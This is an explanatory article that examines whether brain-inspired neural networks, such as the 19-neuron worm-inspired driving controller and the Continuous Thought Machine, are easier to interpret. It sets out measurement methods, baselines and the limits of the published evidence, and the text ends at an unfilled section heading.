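# Are brain-inspired neural networks easier to interpret? How the claims are measured, and whether small-scale evidence transfers

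## What does it mean to say that a brain-inspired network is interpretable?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through many simple arithmetic units. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between these units, so the finished network comes without an explanation of how it works. Interpretability research tries to provide one. In a brain-inspired network, the designers modelled the wiring, neuron dynamics, learning rule or division into parts on a nervous system. They often describe these networks as easier to understand than conventional deep networks, but this can refer to at least four different claims, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

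### Conventional networks and what designers borrow from brains

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights make up most of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network's activity is the set of values its neurons output for a given input.

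A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state forward from each step to the next. The small recurrent networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection from the Alignment Research Center, update that state by the rule

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W hₜ + V xₜ)

where xₜ is the item at step t, hₜ is the list of neuron activities, and W and V are grids of weights. Networks that follow so plain a rule tend to lose old information over long sequences. The two standard remedies, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), add gates: values between 0 and 1, computed afresh at each step, that fix how much of the old state to keep and how much new material to write.

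Most language models today are transformers, which can use all the preceding text at every point. Their central operation is attention. For each word, the network computes weights over the earlier words and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. In "the cat slept because it was tired", attention can carry information from "cat" to the position of "it". A layer of ordinary neurons follows each attention step.

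Designers borrow from brains in roughly six ways, often several at once. Some networks have sparse wiring, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Some give each neuron its own dynamics, so its output depends on its recent history as well as its present input. In networks with sparse activity, few neurons are active at any moment; in spiking networks, they communicate by brief pulses. Some models have synapses that change during use, which lets the connections hold recent information. Others are divided into separate modules, or into fast and slow parts, with one part updating at every step and another only occasionally. In a survey of the field, Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) list synaptic plasticity and sparse spiking among the main design principles from neuroscience.

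The label "brain-inspired" has no clear boundary. In a mixture-of-experts design, a gating network sends each input to a few of many sub-networks. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025), another survey, compares this design to specialised brain regions, but it is also common in large language models that nobody markets as brain-like.

### Why brain-like structure might help

The case for optimism starts with how brains differ from artificial networks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) cites work suggesting that artificial networks represent information in a denser and more tangled way than brains do. Neurons with similar preferences also sit near one another in the brain, within specialised areas, so an investigator who knows where a neuron is can make a first guess at what it does. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) describes a training method based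 on this idea. The method gives artificial neurons positions in space, penalises long connections more than short ones, and swaps neurons during training to bring connected ones closer together.

Another argument for sparse wiring is more mechanical. Suppose a neuron in a later layer has to respond to pictures that contain a tree. If it receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, it can detect the tree from a faint pattern spread over hundreds of them. If it has only two or three inputs, it cannot, so training would favor representing "tree" in a single neuron, where a person could also find it.

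Brains themselves are not easy to interpret. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished three forms of transparency (of the whole model, of its parts and of its learning algorithm) and observed that humans have none of them. People explain their decisions fluently even though the mechanism that produces those decisions is hidden.

The contrast with conventional networks is also less sharp than it looks. Mineault and colleagues themselves caution that modules can emerge in generic networks whose units all start out equivalent. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found such modules in language models that nobody had designed to have them. Across 46 tasks in language and in formal, social and physical reasoning, the models used overlapping neurons for tasks that engage the same brain network in people,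 and different neurons for tasks that engage different brain networks.

### Four tools

Most of the evidence on interpretability comes from a handful of methods, including probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a variable from a network's internal activity. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a three-neuron network whose activity, averaged over many contexts involving cats, is (0.8, 0, 0.35). Those numbers define a direction, and the further new activity lies along it, the more likely the input concerns cats. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

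Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular part of its activity. Researchers remove or overwrite that part and see how the network's behaviour changes. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) reports that DeepMind researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers, including easily interpreted "cat neurons". Performance hardly changed, and the neurons with the clearest meanings were not especially important.

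A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses another network's activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use it because the original network may store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. In an artificially simple 512-neuron model, one such feature appeared to represent God. Astral Codex Ten adds that such features later proved vaguer than they had seemed, and that a "God" feature might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no religious connection.

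Finally, the random control repeats the measurement on an untrained network, a random direction or a random set of units. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the weights of language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models. In many settings, a standard automatic score for how well short descriptions fit the features was about as high as for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. Without this control, a researcher could easily have attributed the trained models' scores entirely to learning.

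### Four claims that often run together

Lipton complained in 2016 that many papers proclaim their models interpretable as if it were an axiom. *Rethinking Intelligence* (2026) still does this by including "high interpretability" in its definition of a brain-like neuron network, alongside self-organised structure and the capacity to evolve. A definition cannot be false, so it provides no evidence that these networks are interpretable. There must be some observation that would count against an empirical claim, and that observation differs from claim to claim.

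**The network is small enough to read whole.** Lipton calls this simulatability, meaning that a person can use the input and the parameters to work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. The best support would be an account, derived from the weights, that correctly predicts how the network behaves on new inputs, including how often it makes errors. The claim fails if analysts can see every weight and still cannot give such an account.

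Even a very small network can be hard to understand in full. ARC's researchers studied recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For one with 10 parameters, they derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights, very close to the measured rate. They believe they more or less understand another with 32 parameters. They could not fully explain a third, which has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. They worked out that five of its neurons compute running maxima and close variants, but most of the other eleven have denser connections, and the partial account did not yield an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. The best-known worm-inspired driving controller has 19 neurons, more than this third network, so its neuron count does not show that anyone can understand all of it. Size can also matter more than the type of model. Lipton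 noted that a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

**One meaning is that each unit in the network responds to one concept and to nothing unrelated.** Such a unit is called monosemantic. A unit is whatever the researcher interprets, such as a neuron, a synapse or a learned direction in activity. The claim is supported if, for a random sample of units, a short description of each predicts its activity on new inputs, including its weak responses. If a unit also responds to something unrelated, the claim is false for that unit. A few hand-picked examples can't establish the claim for a whole network, because almost any network has some neurons that appear to respond to only one concept.

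The share of neurons that count as interpretable depends heavily on how strict the description has to be. In 2023 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, used newer AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 and estimated in October 2026 that about 70% have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Both figures are for the same network, but the tools and the standard of judgement changed between them. One neuron in an image model was long a standard example of mixed meaning because it fired for both cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata now reads it as a detector of pointed, V-shaped contours. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that this notion of a single meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes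 UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, also warned against treating the rise from 1.7% to the 90% that Cammarata estimates for a newer model as a like-for-like gain.

Whoever is right about the threshold, the conventional baseline (the standard network trained on the same task for comparison) is already somewhat interpretable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary transformer neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. A brain-inspired model with many readable neurons is therefore easier to interpret only if it improves on that baseline.

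**Researchers can watch the network's steps.** In one sense this is true of every artificial network. Mineault and colleagues list complete access to weights and activity among the advantages that AI researchers have over neuroscientists. A stronger claim is that the visible steps produce the answer. Suppose a network solves mazes while a picture shows its attention moving along the correct path. If researchers push the attention into a side passage and the answer goes wrong at that point, they have a reason to trust the picture. They don't have that reason if the answer stays the same, or if an untrained network produces equally persuasive pictures. Lipton classed such visualisations as post-hoc explanations, which can be useful without revealing the mechanism.

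**Its parts have distinct jobs.** The natural test is to ablate a part and check that this harms its supposed job, harms other jobs much less, and does more harm than ablating an equally large random set of units. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) ran this test on Command A+, a language model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. They used the routing of inputs to pick six families of 16 experts that seemed devoted to Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, mathematics, code and general knowledge, and fixed their hypotheses before ablating anything. A family passed if ablating it did more harm than the random control and the greatest harm to any other job was at most a third of the harm to its own.

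The routing alone would have suggested six specialised families, but only the Arabic family passed the researchers' stricter statistical rule. Removing it raised the model's prediction error on Arabic text by 1.80 nats (a logarithmic unit) per token, compared with 0.64 for the random control. The largest side effect was an increase of 0.43 on English. The Spanish family looked like a module on one collection of texts but not on another. The mathematics family looked separate when the researchers scored the likelihood of the correct solution, but when they scored accuracy, removing it also damaged general reasoning. These results come from one model, and the accuracy tests were small.

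### More interpretable than what?

"More interpretable" is a comparison, so it needs a score, a conventional baseline and a statement of what the researchers held equal. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) scores models by the size of their circuits, the subsets of units and connections that suffice for given behaviours. It uses ordinary dense transformers as the baseline and holds pretraining loss (error at predicting text) roughly equal. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the same procedure to sparse and dense models and finds readable meanings for up to 20–30% of the influential nonzero weights in the sparse models, against 0–3% in the dense ones.

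Claims about brain-inspired models often rest on a looser comparison between a small new network and large conventional ones that readers already know are opaque. The table lists the possibilities.

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| **Brain-inspired** | A: a worm-inspired controller with a few dozen neurons | B: a brain-inspired language model with millions of parameters |
| **Conventional** | C: an LSTM or GRU with a few dozen cells | D: a transformer with millions of parameters |

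Comparing A with D changes design and size together. Write each letter for that network's score, and the gap splits in two:

A − D = (A − C) + (C − D)

The first bracket is the effect of design among small networks. The second is the effect of size, along with any other differences between a small LSTM and a large transformer. Suppose A scores 80 and D scores 20. The brain-like design contributes nothing to that gap if C also scores 80 and accounts for all of it if C scores 20, so we can't know the design's contribution without measuring C. Even if A − C is large, B − D remains unknown, because an advantage among small networks may shrink or vanish among large ones.

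Holding size equal also takes care, because a size-matched comparison can equate either cells or parameters, and an LSTM cell has four sets of incoming weights where a plain recurrent neuron has one. A performance-matched comparison instead equates success at the task and lets size vary. Designers can reasonably argue for this second comparison, because if brain-like structure lets 20 neurons do what would otherwise take thousands, the small size is a benefit of the design. But that argument also depends on C, since it holds only if a conventional network of 20 cells, trained with equal care, does the task worse.

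## Is the 19-neuron driving controller clearer than an ordinary network of the same size?

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) introduced the 19-neuron driving controller and compared it with much larger conventional networks, so it doesn't show whether the controller is clearer than an ordinary network of the same size. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) came closer by scoring small controllers from the same worm-inspired family against LSTMs, GRUs and other designs with comparable numbers of cells. The worm-inspired design did best on one central score in all three tasks, but its lead was wide in only one. Other designs beat it on other scores, and the way the researchers built the scores may account for part of its lead.

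### Nineteen neurons behind a larger front end

A neural circuit policy (NCP) is a small recurrent network that turns inputs into commands such as a steering angle. The driving controller is an NCP with 19 neurons, 32 inputs and 253 connections, called synapses. Its wiring and the way its neurons' activity changes over time draw on the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons.

The wiring has four layers. Sensory neurons pass the inputs to interneurons, which feed command neurons, which drive the motor neurons that produce the output. Command neurons also connect to one another, so activity can circulate among them. The driving controller has 253 synapses, about a quarter of the 969 needed to link all 32 inputs and all 19 neurons to every neuron. Analytics India Magazine gives a sparsity of about 90% for the worm's own wiring diagram.

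Each neuron follows what the designers call a liquid time-constant equation:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] · x + f(x, I) · A

Here x is the neuron's activity, I is the input, τ and A are constants, and f is a learned function of the input and the current activity. While f stays steady, the activity moves toward fA / (1/τ + f), and its time constant (the time it takes to cover about 63% of the remaining distance) is 1 / (1/τ + f). With τ = 1 second and A = 1, a neuron with f = 0 moves toward 0 with a time constant of 1 second. At f = 1 it moves toward 0.5 with a time constant of 0.5 seconds, and at f = 9 it moves toward 0.9 with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. The input therefore changes how fast the neuron reacts as well as where it ends up, which is why the designers call the time constant liquid. Each of these neurons computes more than a ReLU neuron does, which helps explain how 19 of them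 can steer a car but also makes each one harder to follow by hand.

A computer normally has to solve such an equation in many small steps, which is slow. *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) replaces those steps with a direct formula. Networks that use the formula, known as CfCs, are closely related to NCPs but don't need the worm's wiring.

The 19 neurons receive only 32 numbers, which a convolutional network computes from the camera picture by sliding small pattern detectors across it. AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) puts the system's trainable parameters at 75,000. Even if each of the 253 synapses had ten parameters, they would account for only about 2,500, so the convolutional network must contain well over 90% of the total. Fully explaining how the 19 neurons use their inputs would therefore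 not explain what those inputs represent. If one of the 32 numbers mixed lane markings with shadows, an analyst could understand every control neuron and still not know that the car might swerve at a shadow.

The designers offered two main kinds of evidence that people can understand the system. One is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's response. Ramin Hasani told AIhub that the networks focus on the curbside and the horizon, and described this behaviour as unique among AI systems. The researchers compute these maps from the convolutional layers, so the maps are evidence about those layers and not about the worm-inspired part. A sensible-looking map still needs a further test, such as covering the curb in the image and checking whether the steering changes.

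The other kind of evidence is the activity of single cells. Lechner and colleagues plotted the output and time constant of every neuron while the car drove. Hasani concluded that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified." With so few neurons, it is practical to inspect a plot of each one. But a plot in which a neuron's activity rises on left-hand bends shows only a correlation. The neuron may not cause the turn, and it may also respond to other things.

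The conventional networks in the study were a convolutional network, an LSTM and a CT-RNN (a continuous-time recurrent network with simpler neurons). Synced (2020) reports that the whole NCP system was 63 times smaller than the convolutional network, and that its control network was 970 times sparser than the LSTM's and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN's. The LSTM ratio is almost exactly four times the CT-RNN ratio, and an LSTM cell has four sets of weights, so the two networks probably had the same number of cells. One figure in the study shows 64 LSTM cells beside 13 NCP cells, under a heading about how concise their dynamics are. Readers will find 13 plots easier to take in than 64, regardless of what the neurons are doing.

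In the study, the LSTM did best on recorded data but did not drive properly once the researchers disturbed its input. They report that the NCP was more robust. This supports the NCP design as a controller, but it does not show that the LSTM's cells were harder to understand. The researchers did not train a 19-cell LSTM to test that.

### How to score a neuron with a decision tree

Wang and colleagues tried to measure the difference in a study that included small conventional networks. It was not an independent check, because Hasani and Daniela Rus worked on both studies. They trained six kinds of controller: a fully connected network without memory, a GRU, an LSTM, an ODE-RNN (whose state follows a learned differential equation), a CfC and an NCP. They matched the number of cells but not the number of parameters. They scored one layer in each controller, with four cells for balancing a pendulum,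 ten for making a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah run, and eight for driving in a simulator built from real road footage.

The driving NCP in this comparison had 30 neurons (20 interneurons, 8 command neurons and 2 motor neurons) rather than 19, and its convolutional front end supplied 1,280 inputs instead of 32. The results therefore concern the design in general, not the 19-neuron controller that made it well known.

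The method uses decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. After training a controller, the researchers ran it 100 times and recorded the state of the world and each neuron's activity at every step. For each neuron, they then fitted a tree that predicts its activity from the state of the world. Each route from the top of the tree to the bottom, called a decision path, gives a short description of a situation.

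The pendulum provides examples of these descriptions. Its state consists of an angle, which is zero when the pendulum is upright, and an angular velocity. The tree for one NCP command neuron tests only whether the velocity is above 0.33. Another neuron's tree has five paths. Two cover low and middling velocities, and the other three cover velocities above 0.44, split by whether the angle is below −1.31, above 1.44 or in between. A person can read those three as "swinging clockwise" while "hanging to one side", "hanging to the other" or "near the top". Every tree was short by design, because the researchers allowed at most three tests in a row and required each path to cover at least 10% of the data.

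A second classifier works in the opposite direction, inferring from a neuron's activity which path the neuron is on. A person could then, in principle, identify the situation by watching the neuron.

From the trees, Wang and colleagues calculated three scores for how cleanly the neurons separate situations. The simplest is response variance:

Variance = average, over neurons i and paths k, of Var(zᵢ / Zᵢ) while the system is on path k

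Here zᵢ is the neuron's activity and Zᵢ is its range. A low value means that the neuron's activity is roughly the same whenever the same description applies. The square root of the variance gives the typical scatter as a fraction of the neuron's range. In driving, this is about 8% for the NCP (variance 0.0068) and about 13% for the LSTM (variance 0.0172).

The mutual information gap asks whether one neuron stands out as the place to look for a given situation. It uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of it. Mutual information, I(z; P), is the number of bits by which knowing z reduces the uncertainty about P. The researchers pooled the paths from all of a network's trees into one list P₁ to P_K and treated each as a fact that is true or false at any moment. In slightly simplified notation, their score is:

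Gap = average over k of [ I(z_best; Pₖ) − max over other neurons j of I(zⱼ; Pₖ | Qⱼ) ] / H(Pₖ)

z_best is the neuron that carries the most information about path Pₖ, and Qⱼ is the path that neuron j matches best. The bar means "given that Qⱼ is known".

Suppose a pendulum spends half its time on the left, so that "on the left" has an entropy of one bit. Neuron A is active exactly when the pendulum is on the left, so it carries the full bit. Neuron B agrees with "on the left" 75% of the time, so it carries 0.19 bits. Ignoring Qⱼ for now, the gap for this path is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. If B agreed 90% of the time, it would carry 0.53 bits and the gap would fall to 0.47. If B were an exact copy of A, the gap would be zero, because both neurons would carry the same information.

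The correction with Qⱼ accounts for situations that tend to occur together. Suppose neuron B tracks "swinging clockwise", which agrees with "on the left" 75% of the time. B then carries information about the left side only because of how pendulums move. Once we know the direction of the swing, B adds nothing, and the gap for "on the left" rises to 1. This seems fair, but the correction also hides exact duplicates, the clearest case of two neurons tracking the same thing. If B is a copy of A, the path it matches best is "on the left" itself. Given that path, B again adds nothing, so the gap is 1 instead of 0.

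The researchers could not easily calculate the corrected overlap, so they used a lower bound instead. Because the formula subtracts the overlap, the published gaps are, if anything, too large. All six designs are affected, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Modularity turns the question around and asks whether each neuron is about only one situation:

Modularity = average over neurons i of 1 − Σ I(zᵢ; Pₖ | P*)² / [(K − 1) · I(zᵢ; P*)²]

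P* is the neuron's best-matching path, and the sum runs over all the others. A neuron that carries one bit about its best match and half a bit about every other path would score 0.75, even though it isn't specialised. If it carried half a bit about only one in ten of the other paths and none about the rest, it would score 0.975. Scores therefore cluster near 1, and a difference in the second decimal place may or may not matter.

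### Results on three tasks

The table gives the average gap for all three tasks and further results for driving. "Rules" is the total number of threshold conditions in a network's trees, so a lower number means a shorter explanation. "Distance" is the share of the route the car covered without crashing.

| Design | Gap, pendulum | Gap, HalfCheetah | Gap, driving | Modularity, driving | Rules, driving | Distance, driving |
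|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.301 | 0.182 | 0.135 | 0.970 | 92 | 1.00 |
| GRU | 0.276 | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.980 | 60 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | 0.230 | 0.145 | 0.195 | 0.985 | 70 | 1.00 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.306 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.977 | 94 | 0.42 |
| CfC | 0.289 | 0.160 | 0.139 | 0.968 | 107 | 0.99 |
| NCP | 0.365 | 0.216 | 0.390 | 0.977 | 66 | 1.00 |

For the pendulum, each figure is an average over five training runs from different random starting points. The NCP had the largest gap, 0.365, with a spread of 0.052 between runs. The ODE-RNN came second with 0.306 and a spread of 0.041. The NCP's lead is moderate, only a little larger than the variation between runs of the same design, and it depends somewhat on how finely the trees could divide the data. Wang and colleagues tried five settings for this, and the NCP had the largest gap in four. In the fifth, where every path had to cover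 at least 20% of the data, the fully connected network led by 0.380 to 0.343.

The pendulum results are mixed on other measures. The LSTM had the lowest variance, and the CfC had the shortest explanations, with 20 rules against 26 for the NCP and 39 to 54 for the rest. The NCP had the highest modularity in the main results, at 0.9551 against 0.9096 for the GRU. But the GRU scored 0.9550 in the robustness check at what appear to be the same settings, which would make it a tie. The NCP was also one of the weaker controllers, with an average reward of −557 against a target of −500, while the LSTM reached −468.

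HalfCheetah offers better evidence that the NCP has simpler trees. They needed 81 rules in total, against 148 to 171 for the other five designs. The NCP averaged 3.9 paths per neuron (spread 0.25), and no other design averaged fewer than 5.6. Chance variation between runs is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. The NCP's lead on the mutual information gap was much weaker, at 0.216 (spread 0.042) against 0.188 (spread 0.029) for the ODE-RNN. The NCP also performed well, with an average reward of 5,823 and by far the least variation between runs.

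In driving, the NCP's gap was 0.390, twice the next largest, the LSTM's 0.195. But Wang and colleagues give no spread for the driving results and do not mention repeated runs. On the pendulum, the largest spread for any design was 0.111, for the CfC. If the driving results varied that much, the NCP would probably still be ahead, but the factor of two would be unreliable. No single design was best on all the other driving scores. The NCP had the lowest variance, the LSTM and the GRU had higher modularity, and the GRU had slightly shorter explanations but drove slightly worse.

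The researchers also checked whether the explanations were correct. They inferred a decision path from each neuron's activity and counted how many of the path's threshold conditions were actually true at that moment. On the pendulum, 47% were true for the NCP and 30% for the fully connected network, so more than half of the conditions a person would read off the NCP's neurons were false. A threshold that splits the data in half would be right half the time by chance. In driving, the figures were 62% for the GRU and 60% for the NCP. So even when a neuron has a short, readable description, its activity may not be a reliable guide to what is happening.

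### Other explanations for the lead

Each network was tested on its own list of situations, because the paths in the formula for the gap came from that network's trees. A fair comparison would measure how cleanly all six designs represent the same situations, such as "drifting toward the right edge of the lane". A network whose neurons follow a few simple thresholds gets a short list of simple situations, while a network with more complicated neurons gets a longer list that is harder to match cleanly. Wang and colleagues found that designs with a larger gap tended to have shorter explanations, with rank correlations between about 0.4 and 0.8, and took this as a sign that the gap tracks how easily people can understand a network. But they derived both numbers from the same trees, so some correlation was likely anyway.

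The researchers also fitted each network's trees to data recorded while that network was in control, so the data differed between networks. A good controller keeps the pendulum near the top, so its data cover fewer angles than those of a poor controller, which lets the pendulum swing through all of them. Similarly, the NCP's steady performance on HalfCheetah could have made its neurons easier to describe just because a regular gait contains fewer situations. Feeding the same recorded input sequence to all six networks would remove this difference.

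Short explanations can come from neurons that have little to do with the task. In driving, one of the NCP's eight command neurons had no tree because none of the questions helped to predict its activity. The GRU and the LSTM had one such neuron each. A neuron like this adds no rules to the total, which makes the network look simpler, but an analyst would count it as unexplained. The cause may be the choice of variables. They were speed, steering angle, position relative to the lane, heading error and road curvature, so a neuron that responded to shadows or the brightness of the sky would appear to respond to nothing.

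Duplicate neurons can also shorten explanations. In the published HalfCheetah trees, two of the NCP's ten command neurons each have a single test, and the tests are nearly identical. One checks whether the angle of the rear foot is above −0.05, and the other whether it is above −0.04. Both neurons are easy to read, and their overlap hardly reduces the corrected gap. But switching one off to test its role might have no visible effect, because the other would carry the same signal. CfC networks show a similar pattern on the pendulum, where two of the four neurons split the angle at −0.03 and −0.05. Neurons that duplicate each other seldom contradict each other, and the CfC also had the fewest logical contradictions between its neurons in that task.

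In the NCP, the researchers scored only the command neurons and not the interneurons, which outnumber them by two to one or more. They gave the conventional recurrent networks an extra unscored layer the same size as the interneuron layer, so the number of cells is balanced. But the extra layer in the GRU and the LSTM has no memory, and the scored layer contains the network's entire recurrent state. The NCP's interneurons follow the liquid equation and have their own state, so some of the NCP's memory could be outside the part that the researchers examined.

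This could matter because the trees predict a neuron's activity from the present state of the world. If a neuron stores something from two seconds ago, its activity will look noisy by this measure even if the neuron has a clear function. If the NCP kept more of its memory in the interneurons, its command neurons would look less noisy for that reason alone. The fully connected network is a partial check because it has no memory. It came a close third on the gap for the pendulum but last in driving, so a lack of memory cannot be the whole explanation.

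Another result gives reason to doubt that these scores measure overall clarity. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a Decision Transformer, a transformer trained to choose actions, on HalfCheetah. They scored 128 of its values, compared with ten for each small controller. Its modularity was 0.981 and its variance 0.007, both slightly better than the NCP's 0.979 and 0.011. Its gap was 0.167, lower than the NCP's but higher than those of the small LSTM and the small CfC. Yet the researchers noted that 128 neurons produce far more rules than a person can comfortably read. An average over neurons doesn't reflect how many rules there are, so it can't be used to judge whether a person could understand the whole network.

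### Tests that go beyond the trees

The most persuasive evidence in the study comes from removing neurons. In the driving NCP, the trees for command neurons 3 and 4 depended mostly on speed, which matters little for staying in the lane, and neuron 7 had no tree. The researchers suspected that the car could drive without these three, and removed the eight command neurons one at a time. The car still covered the whole route without neuron 3 or neuron 7, and 97% of it without neuron 4. Removing any one of the other five cut the distance to 29% or less. A random choice of three neurons out of the eight would pick these three only 1 time in 56.

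This is a proper use of ablation, because a description of a neuron led to a prediction that came true. The result supports the claim that a person can learn something real about a small NCP from its trees. It does not show an advantage over the LSTM, because the researchers did not repeat the test on any other design. The LSTM and the GRU also had neurons without trees, and removing those would have been the obvious comparison.

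They also examined two of the HalfCheetah neurons. Neuron 7's activity rose and fell with the phases of the robot's stride. Neuron 3 seemed to signal two problems, with one range of activity for a foot that touched down too early and another for the start of a forward flip. To check this, they measured how far the robot moved in the following steps. After an apparent early touchdown, the reward for the next step was 5.4, compared with 6.2 otherwise. After an apparent flip, the reward was higher than otherwise at first (7.1 compared with 5.4) but lower within four steps (5.0 compared with 6.7), which fits a robot that lurches forward and lands badly. But these were only two of ten neurons, chosen as examples. On the pendulum, Wang and colleagues observed that the pattern they had found in the NCP's neurons could also appear in other designs with similar functions.

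An appendix to the study reports a test with ten participants. They saw the view from the car and the rules that the method had inferred from the neurons, then predicted which of two steering angles the controller would choose. They answered correctly 64.8% of the time for the NCP and 60.3% of the time for the other designs pooled. The spreads were 6.5 and 5.3 percentage points, so with ten people the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants could also tick a box to say that the rules were not helping. They left it blank for 97% of the NCP questions and 81% of the others.

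Asking people to predict what a controller will do is a good way to test whether they understand it, but these participants could also see the road. The two angles always pointed in opposite directions, and anyone who drives can often tell from a picture which way the car should turn. The researchers concluded from the scores above 50% that the rules were useful, but they had no group that saw the picture without the rules. They also pooled the results for the other designs, so we cannot tell whether people found the NCP easier to predict than the LSTM or the GRU. Wang and colleagues called it a minimal experiment and asked for a more thorough one.

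### Wiring or neuron dynamics?

If NCPs do have cleaner neurons, either of the ideas borrowed from the worm, sparse wiring or liquid dynamics, could be responsible. The CfC results suggest it is the wiring. CfCs come from the same line of work on liquid neurons, but Wang and colleagues used them without the worm's sparse layers. On the mutual information gap, CfCs ranked fourth of six for the pendulum and fifth for both HalfCheetah and driving. In driving, they also had the lowest modularity, the highest variance and the longest explanations. If liquid dynamics alone made neurons easy to interpret, CfCs should have done better.

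The wiring could plausibly make the driving NCP easier to interpret. Each of its 1,280 inputs connects to only 4 of the 20 interneurons, and each interneuron connects to 5 of the 8 command neurons. The command neurons have six connections among themselves, whereas a plain recurrent layer of that size would have 64. With fewer inputs, a command neuron has fewer ways to mix unrelated signals, which would explain why the NCP's trees on HalfCheetah were so short.

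The networks had the same number of cells but differed in other ways. Between the inputs and the next layer, the driving NCP has 5,120 connections, while a fully connected layer of the same size has 25,600. An LSTM or a GRU with most of its connections removed might have scored just as well without any worm-inspired design. The CfC differs from the NCP in more than its wiring, because it also replaces the liquid equation with its own formula. The study did not test ordinary neurons in the worm's wiring or the original liquid neurons with every connection present, which would have separated the effect of the wiring from that of the neurons. It also did not test random wiring with the same number of synapses, which would have shown whether the worm's particular layout matters or whether any sparse layout would do.

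No other group seems to have repeated the comparison, even without these controls, so the evidence that the controller is clearer than an ordinary network of the same size comes from one study, which two of the design's inventors helped write. The study's strongest result is that NCP command neurons needed about half as many rules on HalfCheetah, and sparse wiring is a more likely cause than liquid neurons.

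## What do pictures of the Continuous Thought Machine "thinking" show when they are tested?

The Continuous Thought Machine (CTM) works on one input for many internal steps. In *Continuous Thought Machines*, its designers Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) offered pictures of those steps as a way to understand the network, and called the internal process "a natural avenue for interpretation". Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, tested the pictures of the CTM classifying photographs and found that the network needs its moving attention to classify a photograph, but that the attention moves in much the same way whatever the photograph contains. Nobody seems to have run such a test on the more striking pictures, in which the CTM's attention follows the correct path through a maze.

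### One tick

The designers call each internal step a tick. The version for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 4,096 neurons and runs for 50 ticks. Before the first tick, a conventional convolutional network turns the photograph into 196 lists of numbers, one for each cell of a 14 × 14 grid. These image features then stay fixed, and every tick has five steps:

1. The network compares a list of numbers called the query, q, with the features kₙ of each grid cell. A better match gets a larger weight, wₙ = exp(q·kₙ/√d) / Σ exp(q·kₘ/√d), where d is the length of the query. The weighted average of the features is the attention output, o. The attention pictures are maps of these weights.
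2. The synapse model, a network that all the neurons share, combines o with the neurons' current activities, z, and gives each neuron a new input value. Neurons exchange information only in this step.
3. Each neuron passes its 25 most recent input values through a small private network, which computes its new activity.
4. The network updates its synchronization matrix, a record of how strongly pairs of neurons have been active together.
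5. One set of learned weights turns some entries of the matrix into a prediction, and another set turns other entries into the query for the next tick.

Each private network has about 1,700 weights, according to Darlow and colleagues' formula. These weights let a neuron respond to a pattern over time, but they also make the neuron harder to follow by hand, as with the driving controller's liquid neurons.

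The entry of the synchronization matrix for neurons i and j at tick t is:

Sᵢⱼ(t) = Σ e^(−r(t−τ)) · zᵢ(τ) · zⱼ(τ) / √[ Σ e^(−r(t−τ)) ]

Both sums run over the ticks τ from 1 to t, and r is a learned decay rate for the pair. With r = 0, all ticks count equally. In that case, if two neurons both have activities of 1, −1 and 1 over three ticks, their synchronization is 3/√3, or about 1.73. If the second neuron's activities were −1, 1 and −1 instead, the synchronization would be about −1.73.

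Shuffling the three ticks would change neither number, so without decay the matrix records which neurons were active together but not in what order. In the ImageNet model, Darlow and colleagues found meaningful decay in only 3 of the 8,196 pairs that feed the prediction. When Hannagan fed the same activities into the matrix in random order, the final accuracy stayed at 72%. This model's readout depends on timing only through which activities coincide, although the designers present neural timing as the core of the CTM.

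### What the pictures show

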